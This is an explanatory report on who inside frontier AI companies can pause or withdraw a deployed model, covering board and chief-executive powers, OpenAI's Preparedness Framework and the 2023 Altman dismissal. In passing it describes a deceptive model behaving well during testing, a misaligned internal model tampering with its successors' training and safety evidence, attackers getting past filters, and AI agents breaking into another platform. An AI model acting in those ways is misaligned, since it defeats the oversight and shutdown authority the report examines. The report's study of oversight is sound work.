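# Who inside a frontier AI company can pause or withdraw a deployed model

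## What it means to take a model offline, and what kinds of authority there are

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable AI models on computers they own or rent, and customers reach those models over the internet, so the company can cut off a model after releasing it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot do this because anyone may keep a copy. A *deployed model* is one in use, whether by customers (external deployment) or by the developer's own staff and systems (internal deployment). *Withdrawal* means ending access to a deployed model for all users, temporarily or permanently. The *release decision* is the separate decision to make a model available in the first place, and most of the rules the leading developers have published concern release.

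Suppose it is late on a Saturday and millions of people are using a model. A monitoring program at the developer flags a few dozen conversations in which the model gave advice on culturing a dangerous pathogen, in a roundabout form that nobody had thought to test for. Someone online claims to have received the same advice. This may be a fault that anyone can reproduce, a trick used by one group of users, or a false alarm. The engineer on duty cannot tell which from the logs, and the chief executive is on a plane.

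Testing a model before release makes incidents less likely but does not rule them out. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to AI incidents, gives several reasons. Some misuse appears only among real users, outsiders find new ways to build on a model long after its release, and a deceptive model might behave well during testing. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company merely raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour. This makes autonomous agents built on the model practical, and some of those agents steal trade secrets. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets new AI laws, likewise treats a one-off test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may turn out to do in the world.

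### From blocking a user to switching everything off

The engineer can do more than leave the model on or shut it down. O'Brien and colleagues sort the options into limits on users, frequency of access, capabilities and uses, with shutdown as the most extreme. The options for the Saturday case, with internal use added, are roughly as follows, in order of severity.

1. Block some users. The company bans the accounts behind the suspect conversations, or admits only customers on a list it trusts. It can also cap everyone's requests per hour, which slows the harm while engineers look for the cause.
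2. Disable a capability. Engineers filter out a class of answers, switch off web browsing, or cut the amount of text that the model can take into account at once, so that it loses the thread of long tasks.
3. Roll back. An earlier version takes the model's place and the service continues. *Rollback* helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, which nobody may know on the night.
4. Withdraw the model for everyone outside the company.
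5. Withdraw it from internal use as well.

A company can combine these, and the milder ones are not always safer. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers get past a model's filters faster than its developer can patch them, and the model gives out a process for developing airborne rabies. The developer considers keeping access open for trusted customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it removes the model altogether. The milder steps also require technical capabilities that a company may not have. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

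Unclear evidence matters so much because withdrawing a model also does harm. Customers' products stop working, and some customers leave for a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries the interruption could lead to deaths. Microsoft recommends "containment before investigation" in its guidance on AI incidents. That advice is easier to follow when containment means blocking an account or disabling a feature, which the company can quickly undo, than when it means cutting off millions of people because of a few dozen conversations.

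Withdrawing a model also does not always end the activity it started. Many deployed models now work as agents, meaning a separate program passes the model's instructions to other software. Perez points out that when a provider stops the model from producing anything new, that program may still carry out the instructions it already has. Withdrawal also does not undo messages already sent or payments already made.

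The last step, ending the developer's own use of the model, is included because that use can be more dangerous than public use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes among its threats a misaligned system (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) that is heavily used inside an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence about its own safety. Turning off public access would not stop that internal use.

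### Who might decide, and by what kind of power

A company's board of directors oversees it on behalf of its owners and chooses the chief executive, who runs it day to day. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That status gives directors a reason to withdraw a model even when doing so would hurt shareholders, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for ordering a withdrawal. A developer's *safety framework*, its published policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to develop or deploy a model, comes closest to assigning that responsibility. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one such framework, and the company describes it as voluntary.

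The powers that these documents hand out come in four kinds, and it is easy to take one for another.

An *approval right* means that an action cannot proceed until the holder approves it. Anthropic sometimes argues that a model adds relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. When its case for going ahead relies heavily on this argument, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*).

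A *veto* is the power to stop something that would otherwise proceed. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to halt a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

Someone in an *advisory role* may recommend a stop but cannot order one. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own staff, is in this position: under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety framework, the leadership "can approve or reject" what the group recommends. (That wording dates from 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version.)

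A *power of appointment* is the power to choose or remove the people who make a decision, but not to make it oneself. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Trustees who disliked how the board handled the Saturday case could replace a majority of it. This would do little about that case, though it might matter a great deal in the next emergency.

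### Formal and practical authority

All four are forms of *formal authority*, the authority that a document grants. *Practical authority* belongs to whoever has the information, access to the systems, and staff who will do as they ask. Different people often hold the two.

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a small model of how they come apart (their "real authority" is effective control over a decision). A boss and a subordinate must choose among projects whose value neither of them knows at the start. The boss finds out with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss knows, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate knows, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. Her expected gain is

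U = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is what her favourite project is worth to her, α (above 0 and at most 1) is the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is what it costs her to inform herself. The middle term covers the cases in which he decides in all but name, and their probability is (1 − E)·e.

In a made-up example, the boss might have a 70 per cent chance of understanding the problem on a working day, and the subordinate an 80 per cent chance. He effectively decides when he understands it and she doesn't, which is 24 per cent of the time. On Saturday night, when she is on a plane and the evidence is unclear, their chances might fall to 10 and 50 per cent. He then decides 45 per cent of the time, although the rules haven't changed. Aghion and Tirole list urgency and overload among the things that shift control to subordinates.

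In another 45 per cent of cases neither of them knows anything, up from 6 per cent. In the model they then do nothing, which has a value of zero. Assuming a value of zero is sensible for a new project, but not for a dangerous AI model that people are already using.

Practical authority requires more than information, because somebody must also be awake and hold the right credentials. An account from OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. The response leads and on-call staff are the people most likely to have access to the controls at the weekend. Perez also distinguishes the technical means of stopping a system from the authority to use them, and he has some evidence that either can be missing. He used two language models to code some 1,400 incidents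 from a public database of AI harms and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80 per cent of those, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. The distinction between means and authority also applies to a laboratory's flagship model, but the proportions do not, because the database includes deepfakes, fraud and robots.

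No document can guarantee that people will obey an order to take a model offline. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The episode shows a board using a formal power and failing to make its decision hold. It was not a test of a safety stop, because Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to worries about safety.

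### What changes once a model is in use

Before a model is released, the right to approve it is powerful because it works even when its holder does nothing. If the person who must approve the release is ill, undecided or travelling, the model stays unreleased. Anyone who wants the launch has to persuade that person, and the delay costs the company money but leaves the public no worse off.

Release reverses the default, so the model now runs unless somebody acts. If the person with the right to approve releases is on a plane and can't be reached, the model stays online. Withholding her approval no longer stops anything, and whoever wants a stop has to make the case for it. An adviser's position is weaker too, since a recommendation that nobody reads over the weekend changes nothing. Taking the model offline requires the power to order a stop. A veto may amount to that power, but only if its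 wording covers more than the release, since a right to halt a launch is of no obvious use a month later.

Developers' safety frameworks often provide only for halting planned deployments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements* (2025). Under one shared element, "Conditions for Halting Deployment Plans", companies commit to stop deploying if a dangerous capability emerges before the right safeguards are ready. Perez read the 2025 and 2026 versions of the main frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and concludes that none of them provides for halting a model already running.

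That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that mentions rolling back or discontinuing a model if serious misuse emerges in production, with "full market removal" as a last resort, though the assessment criticizes the framework for leaving the triggers vague. Second, a company may keep its emergency rules in another document. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a separate incident response plan, under which response teams investigate and, if necessary, "take action to mitigate and contain incidents". That could well include withdrawing a model. So if a company's best-known safety document has no stop rule, that is good evidence that the company designed the document around release, but weaker evidence that nobody there can take a model offline.

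An approval right can regain its force once someone else has switched the model off. One of the measures that O'Brien and colleagues put under shutdown is a ban on redeployment until an independent review approves it. Once the model is off, it stays off unless someone acts, so a person who could not take it offline by withholding approval can delay its return that way.

### Four questions for every role

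Authority to stop a model differs in whether its holder can act alone. Toyota let any worker on its production line pull a cord to pause the line, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest this as one way to distribute the power to stop a model. If a stop needs two signatures or a committee majority, one absent or reluctant person can keep the model running. Sharma asks whether a decision to delay would survive a chief executive's objection.

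Whether a body's power covers models already deployed depends partly on the exact words that grant it. A power over external deployment, meaning what customers can use, may not extend to internal deployment, meaning what staff use.

A power to take a model offline may work even if nobody has ever used it, but there is less reason to count on it. Perez gives an example of people not using a power they had. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, though any of them was free to press the clearly marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

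*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets a standard for how fast a company must be able to act. Detecting a problem and intervening must together take less time than the AI system needs to do something that matters for safety. A board that needs days to convene fails that test for a model that answers in seconds. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to decide in advance who takes over when senior people can't be reached, and to let staff trigger a restriction manually even when the evidence hasn't crossed a preset threshold. Without both measures, an engineer who sees a problem in the logs has to wait until the chief executive can be reached.

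## The board and the chief executive

The chief executive can order a withdrawal without putting it to a vote, and the authority to do this comes from the board of directors. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies. Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law (*Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*) requires every corporation's business to be managed by its board or under the board's direction, unless the law or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document) provides otherwise. Because the board can direct the business without managing it, directors can leave the daily running of the company to someone else.

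Under section 142 of the statute, a company's bylaws or board resolutions establish its officers and their duties, and the statute does not define the chief executive's job. What a chief executive may do without the board's approval therefore depends on documents that outsiders seldom see. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little. Still, taking a faulty product off the market is ordinary management, so a chief executive can order a model offline unless the directors have reserved that decision for themselves.

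Shareholders can't give that order. In 2015 a majority stockholder of a Delaware company tried to appoint its officers directly, and the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, invalidated the attempt. As the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) explains, stockholders may not manage a company's business without specific authority in the statute or the certificate. What they can usually do is remove the directors, with or without cause, by a majority of the votes. A board that withdraws a profitable model against the owners' wishes may get its way this month and lose its seats the next. (Anthropic's several classes of shares complicate this.)

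The board can also delegate almost all of its authority to committees, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, and a committee may consist of a single director. A board concerned that it couldn't meet quickly enough in an emergency could therefore authorise one director in advance to order a model offline. Section 141(f) also lets directors sign a consent that takes effect only if a stated event happens within 60 days. In principle, they could sign a withdrawal order in March that takes effect if the monitoring team confirms a certain kind of misuse in April. Every director must agree, including a chief executive who sits on the board, and any of them may revoke the consent before it takes effect.

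### What public benefit status adds

Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider customers or the public only to the extent that doing so also benefits stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). This limit seldom prevents directors from withdrawing a dangerous model, because a model that teaches people to culture pathogens also harms the business. Delaware's courts leave most business decisions to directors who act loyally and carefully, according to the state's *The Delaware Way*, but the directors would still need to believe that withdrawing the model eventually benefits stockholders.

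Directors of a public benefit corporation may accept a loss that stockholders never recover to protect other people from harm. Section 365(a), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, requires them to weigh stockholders' financial interests, the stated public benefit, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

The first written decision on how directors' duty to balance interests applies when control of a public benefit corporation changes hands dates from 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, which helps international students pay for university, was running out of cash. Its board accepted a rescue that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25 to about 85 per cent by letting them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in a 2021 funding round. Other stockholders sued the directors who had approved the deal, arguing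 that they had not searched hard enough for a better one. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. In a conventional company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that this duty cannot bind directors who must balance three interests, as Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) also reports. His reasoning should help any director who gives up money for the company's stated purpose, although a rescue loan is very different from an AI emergency.

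Section 365(b) would help a director who leaves the model running as much as one who pauses or withdraws it. A director's balancing decision satisfies her duties if she is informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make her interested. She also owes no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help, so someone the model harms cannot sue her for striking the wrong balance.

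Stockholders can sue, but in a private company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares between them. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in the spring of 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so a 2 per cent stake would be worth about $17 billion. Once a company lists its shares on a national exchange, a $2 million stake is enough, which even a small fund could afford. Stockholders would still have to allege facts showing that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or irrational. The statute therefore compels a withdrawal only in extreme cases, for instance if directors refused to look at the evidence, or looked at it and kept the model online without a reason that a sensible person could accept.

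On a Saturday night, the hardest requirement for directors to meet is being informed. Section 141(e) makes a quick decision safer for them because it protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. However, those officers may want the model to stay online. Cooley advises boards to keep minutes showing that they considered all three interests.

### How a board would overrule its chief executive

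Suppose the chief executive reads the logs and decides to keep the model running. To shut it down, the board has to find out about the problem, meet, pass a resolution and get somebody to carry it out. If the chief executive still refuses, the board has to replace him.

The board's weakest point is probably learning that a deployed model has a problem, because directors don't watch the logs and hear about models mainly from executives. Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 to 2023, said in a deposition reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Her testimony was evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission.

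Directors may meet by telephone, and by default a majority of them makes a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision. A majority of those present then decides, so on a board of seven, four directors on a call can act with three votes. The company can require a larger quorum or more votes, or lower the quorum to as little as a third of the directors. Directors may act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing, so a chief executive who sits on the board can prevent this by withholding consent.

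Even a board that can meet within ten minutes may lack the votes to withdraw a model if its members are friends of the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, had considered proposing Sam Altman's removal as chief executive for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a forum copy of part of his sworn evidence from October 2025. He had not planned it because it did not seem feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those who remained were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

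Someone with the right credentials also has to carry out the board's resolution, and that person normally reports to the chief executive through several layers of managers. The directors can send the order to another officer, but she then has to choose between the board and the chief executive, perhaps within the hour.

If the chief executive reverses the order, the board's remaining option is to dismiss him. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify about nonprofit governance, said that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of a board's work, and that a board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. After a dismissal, the model goes offline only if a successor takes the job, follows the board's instruction and keeps enough of the staff to carry it out.

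### Releases that directors may not have known about

OpenAI's directors may have had trouble finding out about releases well before the crisis of November 2023. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Her testimony calls for some caution because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Her complaint was about communication and does not establish that anyone skipped a safety test.

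The dispute over a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, does concern a safety test. OpenAI had an internal safety board, called the "DSB" in the court documents, that was meant to review new models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass this review. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

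In a memo to the independent directors, Sutskever made what seems to be the same accusation and named GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, he said he had heard the story from Murati, so the two accounts rest largely on her word. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released the model without any review. Schizer replied that, if this was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. His reply was an opinion about what directors should tolerate, not evidence of what happened. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Altman, facing broader accusations of dishonesty, mostly asked the lawyers to point him to specific testimony or said that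 he was unaware of the accusations. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but those claims were about the company's charitable purpose, so the outcome does not settle whether Altman released the model without review.

There is a sworn statement that Altman misdescribed legal advice, but it is still unclear whether the review took place. This uncertainty is a problem for the power to withdraw a model, because a director who wanted to stop GPT-4 Turbo over a missing review would have depended on an executive to tell her it was missing, possibly after customers already had the model.

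### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, though nobody was proposing to withdraw a model. The directors sat on the board of a nonprofit that governed the business (OpenAI restructured in 2025). A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholder could vote them out. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, said OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors".

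The board had six members, including Altman and its chairman, Greg Brockman, who was also the company's president. The others were Sutskever and three independent directors: McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; and Helen Toner, of a research centre at Georgetown University. Under Delaware's default rule, a motion before all six needs four votes, and the independent directors would have had only three without Sutskever.

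The directors asked Sutskever for supporting evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo as a disappearing email. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". The memo suggested people the directors might want to question, but Sutskever did not know whether any director had done so.

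In its announcement on Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) said that a board review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the directors' work. It gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive immediately, and the directors said they expected "a seamless transition". They had removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay at the company. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three researchers also left, one of whom led a team evaluating potential risks from AI.

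The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, as Sutskever remembered it, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

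Investors had no vote, but Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI and supplied the computing power OpenAI used to build its models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and any staff who left, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. Hundreds of OpenAI's employees (700, according to Futurism) signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman days earlier, also signed it.

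On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman and Brockman back. McCauley resigned. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. The failed dismissal thus removed from the board some of the people most likely to challenge the chief executive again.

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They ruled out both safety and the pace of development as causes of the dismissal, 9to5Mac (2024) reported. According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted in haste, without warning key stakeholders,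 conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board made only a summary public, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached their findings. However, much of WilmerHale's criticism of the process agrees with what Sutskever and Murati later said under oath.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

One reading is that a board's formal power fails once staff and investors oppose it. Even a critical review agreed that the directors were entitled to dismiss Altman. But OpenAI's structure, which was meant to keep investors from controlling the board, did not prevent Microsoft from offering the employees jobs or the employees from accepting.

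The other explanation is that this particular board handled the firing badly. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and was not satisfied with their answer. She supported Altman's reinstatement and criticised the directors for not following a trustworthy process. She testified that their handling of the firing "caused complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *'My concern with Sam was…'*. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reported that WilmerHale similarly concluded that the directors did not realise the firing would "destabilize" the company. The directors named Murati as Altman's successor, although by her own account she wanted him to remain chief executive.

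Better preparation would surely have helped, but Murati's position suggests it might not have been enough. She had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, so she knew the case better than almost anyone, and she still wanted him to stay. Publishing the memo might have done little to persuade hundreds of colleagues who did not share her grievances.

The directors also had a reason for secrecy. Consulting staff, investors and a possible successor could have alerted Altman, and Sutskever believed that Altman would shut the discussions down. If Sutskever was right, the poor preparation was partly a result of the chief executive's practical authority. That somewhat strengthens the first reading, although a single case can't show how a more experienced board would have fared.

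Ordering a model offline would probably strain a board less than this dismissal did. The order can be temporary, only a few people are needed to carry it out, and the company's leader stays in place. A chief executive might well comply to avoid a public fight. The order could also be useful even if the directors later gave way. If they had ordered a model they thought was dangerous offline on that Friday, and the staff had obeyed at first, four days might have been long enough to find out whether the fault was real.

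On the other hand, withdrawing a model loses the company customers and revenue from the first hour, so investors would have a reason to object immediately. The directors would also find it harder to explain their decision. OpenAI's board could have given examples of the lack of candour it complained of. A board that withdrew a model because of conversations about how to culture a pathogen could not publish them without spreading the instructions, and would have to ask employees and customers to take much of its case on trust.

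## OpenAI's executives and the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out part of the chief executive's authority over dangerous models. Under the framework, "the CEO or a person designated by them" makes "all final decisions" about the severe risks it covers. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) first examines the evidence and recommends what to do.

On 18 August 2026, a month after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI promised to revise its April 2025 Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*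 (2026) described its latest review process. As far as outsiders can tell, the April 2025 version is still in force.

### How evidence becomes a recommendation

The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area OpenAI asks whether a model could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices enough help to create a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a biological weapon without human intervention when connected to the right equipment.

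Before a covered deployment, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, so that the results come close to what a determined attacker might get out of the model. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The group considers the scores but isn't bound by them. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or recommend a deeper study, for instance with outside experts or laboratory experiments.

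If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more testing, or proposes stronger safeguards or different conditions of use. It is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The listed options don't include withdrawal, because they all concern a "proposed deployment" and there is normally nothing to withdraw yet.

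SAG members are "internal safety leaders" from across the company, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The framework does not give their names or number. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the members and the chair, and members serve one-year terms. A member who keeps annoying the executives can therefore be replaced within a year, even if the member's advice is good. The chair makes the final decision when the group needs one.

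It is less clear who now prepares the evidence. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage.

### Who has the last word

The SAG sends its recommendation to the chief executive or his designate, who can accept any remaining risk and makes the "deployment go/no-go decisions". He can also decide without the SAG, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

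An executive can use this freedom to release a model before the SAG has finished its review, or to withdraw one without waiting to convene anyone. That speed is an advantage when a dangerous model is already in use. But if the SAG wants to withdraw a model and the executive doesn't, the model stays online.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends removing the leadership's ability to override the SAG. Giving the SAG a right to approve releases would add little for a model already in use, so its recommendation to withdraw the model would have to be binding on the company.

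An executive who overrules the SAG leaves a record, because OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive material. The board can reverse the executive's decision.

The executives also control the standard against which the SAG judges a model. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, but the executives decide, as they do on deployments. One clause allows OpenAI to adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

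### The Saturday case under the framework

Suppose the model that gave advice on culturing a pathogen belongs to OpenAI, and the SAG judged its safeguards sufficient months ago. The framework applies to a "new or updated deployment", and this model is neither. A significant change, such as a powerful new feature, would start another review, but a few dozen alarming conversations would not.

A short passage on failing safeguards does apply. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will "validate the information being received" and review whether the safeguards suffice. Nobody has to take the model offline during this process. Microsoft, by contrast, advises containing an incident before investigating it.

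If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, staff can also ask the SAG to fast-track a report, and the SAG's chair should coordinate with the leadership for "immediate reaction as needed to address the risk". OpenAI gives the example of a change in its understanding of a model's safety, so the fast track can cover a deployed model. But it has no deadline, and the chair can coordinate the reaction but can't order it. If the chief executive can't be reached, his power to designate somebody else helps only if he has already used it.

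Safety drills would help too. In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned drills alongside a fast track for emergencies. In the 2025 version, it gave them a lower priority and turned to having testers attack its safeguards continuously. Those attacks show whether the safeguards hold, but not whether an engineer can find the right executive outside working hours.

Most of the framework's duties therefore end at release. The chief executive may still withdraw a deployed model, and the SAG may advise him to, but neither has to.

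### Models that only staff use

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the 2025 text's attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

The framework covers significant agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance what AI can do. A model at the High level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". For a model at the High level in biology, the specific guidelines require safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, although its security must meet a higher standard earlier. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

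At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This is the framework's strongest stop rule, but employees who use a finished model for daily work aren't obviously developing it. Read strictly, the rule could stop the next training run but leave the current model in use throughout the company. However, the framework requires extra safeguards for Critical models even if they are never released to customers, so OpenAI could hardly leave its employees' use unchanged.

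### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to address requirements including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Critics are more worried about having two documents. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, calls the newer Frontier Governance Framework a "narrower, weaker version" of the older document. The newer framework omits the duty to halt development at the Critical level, gives the SAG less to decide, and makes outside expert input something OpenAI "may" seek. It mostly concerns external deployment, and covers internal use "in some cases" where a model might get around its overseers.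 These omissions worry the campaign because breaking the Frontier Governance Framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53.

The criticism is fair on those points, but the newer document is broader in other ways. It adds manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks. Its threshold is also far lower, at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths or serious injuries in the Preparedness Framework.

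It also covers deployed models in slightly more detail. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". Those conditions could serve as triggers for withdrawal, but when the justification fails for a model covered by EU law, OpenAI commits only to a new risk assessment and, where appropriate, an updated report. Its unpublished incident response plan has procedures for rating an incident's severity and notifying the right teams. The public summary does not identify anyone who can order a model offline, and it refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance.

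### What management stopped in 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, mostly on training and releases. These decisions delay future models or disappoint customers waiting for a release, but they don't take away a service that people rely on, so they are weak tests of whether the executives would withdraw a deployed model.

In the closest but least well documented case, OpenAI reportedly disclosed on 20 July that it had paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks, which would mean it withdrew the model from its own staff. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, lists an OpenAI post of that date entitled *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. Without knowing who gave the order and how soon the model stopped running, we can't tell whether the SAG played any part or how well the urgent route works.

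The August measures had two causes. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks. Meanwhile, tests of an unreleased model called Astra showed large advances in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* says the company ran evaluations "over the past few days" and concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI announced a pause in internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Management can evidently act on test results within days. Some of those activities may have involved staff using Astra, but the model had no customers.

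Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reported that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August while holding back some smaller experiments. Amelia Glaese, a vice president, and Saachi Jain, who both oversee safety work, discussed Astra's safeguards with reporters. It remains unclear which executive ordered the pause or the restart, and what the Safety Advisory Group advised.

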